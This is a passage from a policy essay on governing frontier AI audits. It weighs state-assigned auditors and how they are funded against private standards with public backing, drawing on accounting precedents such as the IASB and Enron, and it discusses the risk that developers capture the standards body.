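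The panel also proposed a surcharge on the fees AI companies pay auditors, but the money would go to CalCompute, a public computing service. That would make audits slightly more expensive without making auditors more independent. A levy on developers' revenue could instead fund a common pool from which the state pays the auditors it assigns. Developers would then save no money by asking for fewer audits.

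If the state assigns auditors to developers, it might have only three or four organisations to choose from, because few can assess a frontier model, and some of these have staff who hope to work for a developer one day. A developer can also obstruct an assigned auditor by giving it slow computers and unhelpful documents. The law would therefore have to guarantee access, and the state would need enough in-house expertise to recognise a poor audit.

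### Private standards with public backing

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, makes the most developed case for a private system in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026). He argues that any federal AI agency would answer to a president who can dismiss its officials at will. He also thinks companies have already built much of what a regulator would demand. For example, Microsoft's internal review of sensitive uses of AI has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019. But companies can't provide independent confirmation that they followed their own procedures, so he proposes a written standard and outside auditors who check each developer against it.

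His precedent is accounting. In 1973 professional bodies set up a committee in London to write international standards. For decades its members worked part-time and kept their ties to accounting firms. The SEC refused to recognise the standards unless the committee changed. In 2001 it became a full-time board whose members gave up those ties and were paid by a foundation they did not control. In 2009 a group of public regulators gained a veto over who sits on the board, but no say over what the standards say. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards.

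This design answers part of McCallum's objection, because no single government or company can easily replace the board. But the board is independent because the club wanted something from the SEC and reformed to get it, and its standards matter because governments require companies to use them. The three AI developers planning a Standards Authority face no comparable demand from the federal government. California might create one by rejecting audits against a standard whose authors depended on developers.

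Accounting also shows that a good standard is not enough. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while earning large consulting fees from it. After Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress created a new body to inspect auditors. Standard-setters can also give way to political pressure. In October 2008, as falling markets forced banks to report huge losses, European governments pressed the independent International Accounting Standards Board to let banks avoid reporting some of them. The board changed its rules within days, without its usual consultation.

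The charge of capture is more serious for a body that three developers create. They could write standards that suit their own methods or that a start-up can't afford to meet. They could also agree on a standard easy enough for Osprey to pass, and cite the certificate when anyone complained. Stan reports that Bill Gates considers self-regulation insufficient for AI. However, the people who understand the tests best mostly work for developers or depend on them for access, so a body that excluded them all would struggle to write a good standard. The body could instead take their evidence in public and give the votes to people who had no stake in a developer and would not join one for several years.
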